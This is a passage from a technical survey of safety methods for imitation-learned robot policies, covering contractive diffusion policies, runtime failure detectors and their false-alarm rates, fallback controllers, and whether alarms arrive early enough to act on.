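Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using an expert that flew in a circle reaching the edge of the safe region. The TaSIL policy entered the unsafe region even without disturbances, and adding the adaptive controller didn't keep it out when there were disturbances. Only the full method stayed out, by leaving the circle near the boundary. But they report no violation rate, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on it. The safety term is a penalty, so training can accept less safety in exchange for closer imitation, and they chose ρ empirically instead of deriving it.

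Both methods protect against environment shifts that act like forces on a known robot, but not against new obstacles or camera images that the planner misreads.

### Contractive diffusion policies

A system is contracting if any two of its runs move closer together over time. In *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the denoising steps that produce an action, rather than to the robot's motion. They want small errors in the learned denoiser or the numerical solver to fade before the robot acts. The method doesn't target any particular change in the environment, though more consistent actions may reduce self-induced shift.

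The bound limits how far apart two generated actions can be, given the distance between the noise samples they started from. It depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how neighbouring samples move relative to each other. If this eigenvalue is negative at every denoising step, the samples converge. Training adds a penalty for violating this condition to the usual denoising loss, which encourages contraction but doesn't enforce it. Engineers tune the penalty's weight, γ, for each task.

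Another problem with the theorem is that it states the condition for time running from the clean action towards noise, whereas sampling runs from noise to the action. A flow that contracts in one direction expands in the other, so the condition as stated doesn't establish that sampling contracts. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

In experiments, contractive diffusion policies performed modestly better on average than ordinary ones. On the Robomimic manipulation tasks, the best contractive version succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 88% for an ordinary diffusion policy with the same type of network. On one image-based task, success fell from 88% to 82%. The advantage was larger when the policies trained on only 10% of the data. On a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task, the contractive policy solved three of four tasks. The experiments measured reward and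 task success, and the paper does not prove a limit on the violation probability.

### Does contraction remove the choice between routes?

Contraction suppresses differences between samples, including the difference between left and right. Abyaneh and colleagues argue that their contraction penalty doesn't merge well-separated modes, because the denoising loss still rewards matching the data. In a two-dimensional example, the generated actions gathered near the centre of each mode. But they warn that too strong a penalty could cause mode collapse, and suggest applying it only in the last denoising steps if the actions have many modes. They also criticise an earlier method for enforcing contraction everywhere, which may suppress diversity.

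The inequality of Salmona and colleagues gives a minimum share of samples that must land in the obstacle if the generator contracts everywhere, an inference that Abyaneh and colleagues do not draw. If every pair of samples ends up closer together than it began, the generator's steepness L is below 1. In the running example, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 m and two equally likely routes, at least 38% of the samples must then land in the obstacle, which is no better than fitting a single bell curve to both routes. A policy that keeps both routes and rarely hits the obstacle must therefore push some samples strongly apart, and can contract only within each route. The collapsed policies on Push-T showed that success rates alone would not reveal a lost route.

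A similar inference applies to TaSIL and DRIP, although their papers don't discuss it. If the expert's route depends on which side of the centre line the robot starts, two runs that start at almost the same point can end up 2 m apart, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's runs converge. The theorems can still apply to each route separately if something else chooses the route first. For example, Nath and colleagues' library first selects one verified plan, and the tracking controller then corrects deviations from that plan alone.

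## Detecting unfamiliar situations and handing over control

The certificates in the last section hold only within stated limits on the starting position, the disturbances and the map. Runtime detectors are meant to warn a robot outside those limits while it can still choose another action. At every planning step, they compute a score from the observation or the planner's output and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The robot then brakes, returns to a familiar state or calls a person.

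Engineers usually set the threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and permits 5% false alarms, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19. As with other conformal limits, the 5% is an average over calibration sets, and any one set has a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a false-alarm rate above 10%. Calibrating on successful runs does not limit missed failures. Limiting them would require a representative sample of failures, and collecting one can damage the robot or its surroundings.

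### What the score measures

The most direct score is the distance between the current observation and the training data. Detectors seldom compare raw images. They compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that the planner's network computes from an image. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a score between 0 and 1. With a single recorded observation at distance d, it is approximately

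1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is 0.01 at a tenth of ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and 0.98 at twice ℓ. With many recordings, the full formula takes all of them into account. On ten simulated long tasks, this score worked about as well as comparing two separately trained policies, and computing it was up to 50 times faster. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the arm's position can also show which input is unfamiliar. The method fails if the network gives a new scene nearly the same embedding as an old one.

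Another score is the disagreement among an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. Planners A and B from the section on unfamiliar situations are a small ensemble. For an obstacle 1 m wide, both return y = 1 m. For one 2.4 m wide, planner A still returns 1 m but planner B returns 1.7 m, and this 0.7 m difference can trigger an alarm. But if training had produced planner A twice, the two would agree, the alarm would not trigger, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

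The remaining score compares successive action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions but executes only eight before replanning, it predicts the other eight twice. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean squared difference between the two predictions with the size of the commands, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. This requires no extra samples from the policy. However, a robot that drops an object and carries on steadily without it may still produce consistent chunks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore monitors task progress as well as consistency.

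### Telling a choice from ignorance

If the planner in the running example samples many plans, half at y = −1 and half at y = +1, their standard deviation is 1 m. A planner that spreads its plans evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 m has the same standard deviation, although many of its plans hit the obstacle. A threshold on standard deviation therefore can't distinguish the two planners. It also fails to flag planner A in front of the wide obstacle, because planner A returns y = 1 every time and its standard deviation is zero.

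Uncertainty that comes from having several valid options is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing data is called epistemic. More demonstrations reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) replaces the variance with entropy in a detector called FIPER. The detector sorts the sampled positions into bins and measures how many bins they occupy. With 20 cm bins, two narrow routes have an entropy of 1 bit, while the even spread has about 4.1 bits. This works well for two routes, but sixteen equally likely narrow routes would have 4 bits, almost as much as the even spread.

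FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if, over a short window of time, the entropy is high and the observations are unfamiliar. It measures unfamiliarity with a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs. The trained network's error grows on inputs unlike those runs. The combined rule avoids an alarm when the robot copes well with a new scene, but it would also raise no alarm for planner A, whose entropy is zero.

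Chunk comparison can also raise a false alarm when the robot commits to one of several modes. Before the robot chooses a side of an obstacle, half of its sampled plans go left. Once it has moved a little to the left, nearly all of them do, so about half of the probability has shifted although nothing has gone wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues observe that STAC, an earlier detector that compares such distributions, typically gives high scores at these moments. Ignoring every change of side would also be a mistake, because a robot that keeps switching can hit the obstacle.

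Ensembles need a similar correction. If two policies each go left half the time, a sample from one and a sample from the other are 2 m apart in half of all comparisons, even though the policies are identical. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the policies' velocity fields instead, which describe how each policy moves a noisy sample towards an action. Under ideal conditions, the relative entropy between the two output distributions equals

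the integral from s = 0 to 1 of s/(1 − s) × (average squared difference between the velocities at s),

where s runs from pure noise to the finished action. Two identical policies score zero however many routes they offer. Across three large policies, the rank correlation between this score and task failure was 0.44 to 0.71, compared with −0.12 to 0.50 for the distance between sampled actions. The score could still mislead if each policy had collapsed onto a different route, as happened between training seeds on Push-T. They would then disagree strongly in a familiar scene where both routes are safe.

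Some methods avoid using a second model by treating the weights of a single policy as slightly uncertain. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, found a serious fault in one of them, BayesDiff. A flow policy produces an action in T small steps, and BayesDiff treats the weight errors at different steps as independent. T errors of size 1/T then have a total variance of T × 1/T² = 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. But a wrong weight is wrong at every step, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. In an example with two modes and 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the correct value, while a corrected method came within 1%. Increasing the number of solver steps from 10 to 100 would cut BayesDiff's uncertainty score roughly tenfold, and a threshold set at 10 steps might never trigger an alarm.

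### Detection rates and false alarms

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested nine scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect, which needs data only from successful runs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% across four simulated tasks and about 74% when a real two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. An engineer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat less. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished, which is too late to be useful.

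FIPER's tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used Push-T, altered LIBERO scenes and three tasks on a real arm. Because the tasks differ, the last row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average first alarm, as a share of the longest permitted run |
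|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, best threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER, threshold band with a proven limit on false alarms | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER's two scores, alarm if either is high | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Velocity-field disagreement | about 63% | 19% | not given |

The band in the second row had a target false-alarm rate of 1 to 10%. The measured rate was 16%, which doesn't contradict the proof because the tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the proof doesn't cover. Velocity-field disagreement produced far fewer false alarms than two detectors of unfamiliar observations, which flagged 42% and 46% of successful runs. A second model added 89 ms to each planning step. Used alone, FIPER's entropy score had a balanced accuracy of 74% in the original tests and 61% in the later ones, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of score.

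Detectors can also learn from failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, using both successful and failed runs. It measures the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which would be 50% by chance. On tasks the detector was not trained on, this probability was 78% for the better version of SAFE, 74% for the best distance score and 71% for the spread of ten sampled actions.

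These figures use the highest score from the whole run, including scores from after the failure. When Huang and colleagues used only the first quarter of each run, SAFE's figure on unfamiliar tasks was 65% and ActProbe's was 74%. ActProbe did much worse on a real humanoid robot it had not been trained on. It classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE, while random guessing would get 12 on average.

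### Thresholds in changed conditions

A detection threshold calibrated in familiar conditions can fail in unfamiliar ones, where the detector is most needed. Xu and colleagues gave their robot a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds calibrated on ordinary scenes, many detectors flagged most runs, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new scene helped, but to collect those runs, the robot must first work there without that detector monitoring it.

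*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning during use. Its false-alarm rate stayed at 8–9% in most simulated tests, but rose to 19–37% when changes accumulated and failures became frequent.

### Two systems that act on the score

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, an early example of a detector combined with a fallback. The method forecasts a pedestrian's path with several small neural networks and measures the variance of their predictions in the direction where they differ most. The car plans around the average forecast unless this variance exceeds a threshold, in which case it ignores the forecast and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

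In the hardest test, a simulated pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. SODA-MPC avoided every collision, but the conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues did not, because its safety distances were based on normal pedestrian behaviour. With normal pedestrians, both planners got past the crossing in 60% of runs. Always using the fallback also prevented collisions, but the car never reached its goal. Each method was tested in only 20 simulations, so having no collisions shows only that the collision probability is below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

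The detector flagged 91.3% of the abnormal behaviour, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. Contreras and colleagues then applied it to Trajectron++, a large forecasting model. Abnormal behaviour stood out less there, they think because the model's training encourages its modes to diverge. To compensate, they flagged a whole trajectory if any single step was above the threshold. The detection rate was then 91.7%, but false alarms rose to 13.9% of 6,230 normal trajectories.

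In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) steer the robot back before it reaches an unfamiliar state. Their safe set contains the arm positions from which the camera can see the target object and the view is close to the training views, as measured with the planner's image encoder. They compute this distance for each candidate position by rendering its view from a 3D scene built from the demonstrations. The set is meant to be control-invariant, so that some action always keeps the arm inside it. A recovery controller keeps the arm in the set while changing the planner's action as little as possible.

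The experiments tested two diffusion policies on lifting an object in simulation and on sorting sweets with a real arm. The cluttered scenes contained similar-looking objects, and the policies for those scenes were trained on cluttered demonstrations. The shifted scenes combined new starting positions, disturbances during the run and unfamiliar objects. The table gives success rates with and without recovery.

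| Robot and policy | Clean | Cluttered | Shifted from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Crossway Diffusion | 92% → 100% | 50% → 79% | 48% → 90% |
| Simulated, Diffusion Policy | 68% → 99% | 80% → 92% | 35% → 89% |
| Real, Crossway Diffusion | 60% → 87% | 59% → 84% | 42% → 84% |
| Real, Diffusion Policy | 70% → 85% | 68% → 86% | 45% → 83% |

Recovery helped even in clean scenes, which suggests that the policies' own errors often led them away from familiar views. But Ahmed and colleagues promise only the highest success rate the policy can attain. They don't guarantee freedom from collisions, so the arm could knock over a vase while keeping a perfect view of its target.

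The formulas as printed also don't support the claimed proof. The function that defines the safe set is a product of two scores that are never negative, so requiring it to be at least zero excludes nothing. The recovery constraint limits how fast this function may rise, when it should limit how fast it falls. The success rates are good evidence that some form of recovery helps, but they don't establish a guarantee.

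### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm is useful only while a safe response still exists. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s and an unfamiliar obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead. With brakes of 7.5 m/s², the car needs 15 m to stop, so it must start braking within

(40 − 15)/15 ≈ 1.7 seconds.

If the detector computes a score every half second and waits for three high scores, the alarm comes after 1.5 seconds. Computing takes another 0.1 seconds, so the car has covered 24 m when it starts to brake, and it stops 1 m short of the obstacle. On a wet road, braking at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. Handing control to the driver is even worse, because if the driver needs two seconds to react to the alarm, the car covers the remaining 16 m before anyone touches the brake.

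Raising an alarm after a single high score would save a second, but Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that deciding from one step at a time flagged most successful runs and gave only slightly earlier warnings. Published warning times don't show whether an alarm comes early enough. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised an alarm in 48% of failing runs before the shortest time any successful run had taken, compared with 39% for a version that had stopped learning. The paper notes that a failure may already be unrecoverable by then.

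False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a planner fails in 1% of runs, and its detector has the same rates as velocity-field disagreement, detecting 63% of failures and raising false alarms in 19% of successful runs. The detector then raises about 30 false alarms for every correct one, and the person receiving them may stop taking them seriously.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing or while a robot arm is lifting a patient. If one stop in 50 causes an accident, the false alarms add almost 0.4 percentage points to the violation probability. The detector would remove only 0.63 points even if every correct alarm came in time and prevented a violation. Handing over to another controller carries a similar risk. Keller and colleagues tested referral to a stronger policy and measured the gain in success, which can be negative when the second policy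 does worse than the first.
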